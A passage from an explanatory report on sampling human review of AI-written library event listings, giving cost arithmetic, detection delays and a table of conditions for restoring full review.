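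Suppose the city publishes 40 library events a day and each takes 2.5 minutes to review, for a total of 100 minutes. If the desk instead checks eight a day at 4 minutes each, it saves 68 minutes a day. The 300 blind checks, also at 4 minutes each, take 20 hours, so the desk recovers that time after about 18 working days. A large platform saves far more, because the test takes about 300 checks whether a class has 40 items a day or 40,000.

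The continuing sample detects sudden problems slowly. If the flaw rate jumped to 5%, it would take just over seven working days at eight checks a day to have a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. By then the desk would have published about 15 flaws. A bug caused such a sudden jump at Meta in late 2025, briefly more than doubling the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The desk should therefore return to full review after any known change instead of waiting for the sample to reveal a problem.

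| What happens | What the desk does |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its sources change | Restores full review until 300 new blind checks find no serious flaw |
| A check or complaint reveals one serious flaw | Finds the cause and holds similar drafts |
| A second serious flaw appears within 300 sample checks | Restores full review and repeats the blind checks |
| Nobody has done the sample checks for a week | Restores full review until they resume |
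| A storm or other emergency makes the calendar unreliable | Stops publishing AI drafts in this class |

If the true flaw rate were 2% and the auditor recognised every flaw, the auditor would find a second flaw within 300 checks about 98% of the time. But at eight checks a day, 300 checks take more than seven weeks, which is another reason to use this procedure only where an error does little harm.

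The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. The desk must be able to free the 100 minutes a day that full review would take. If it has given that time to other work, it should stop publishing AI-written library events until it can review them again.
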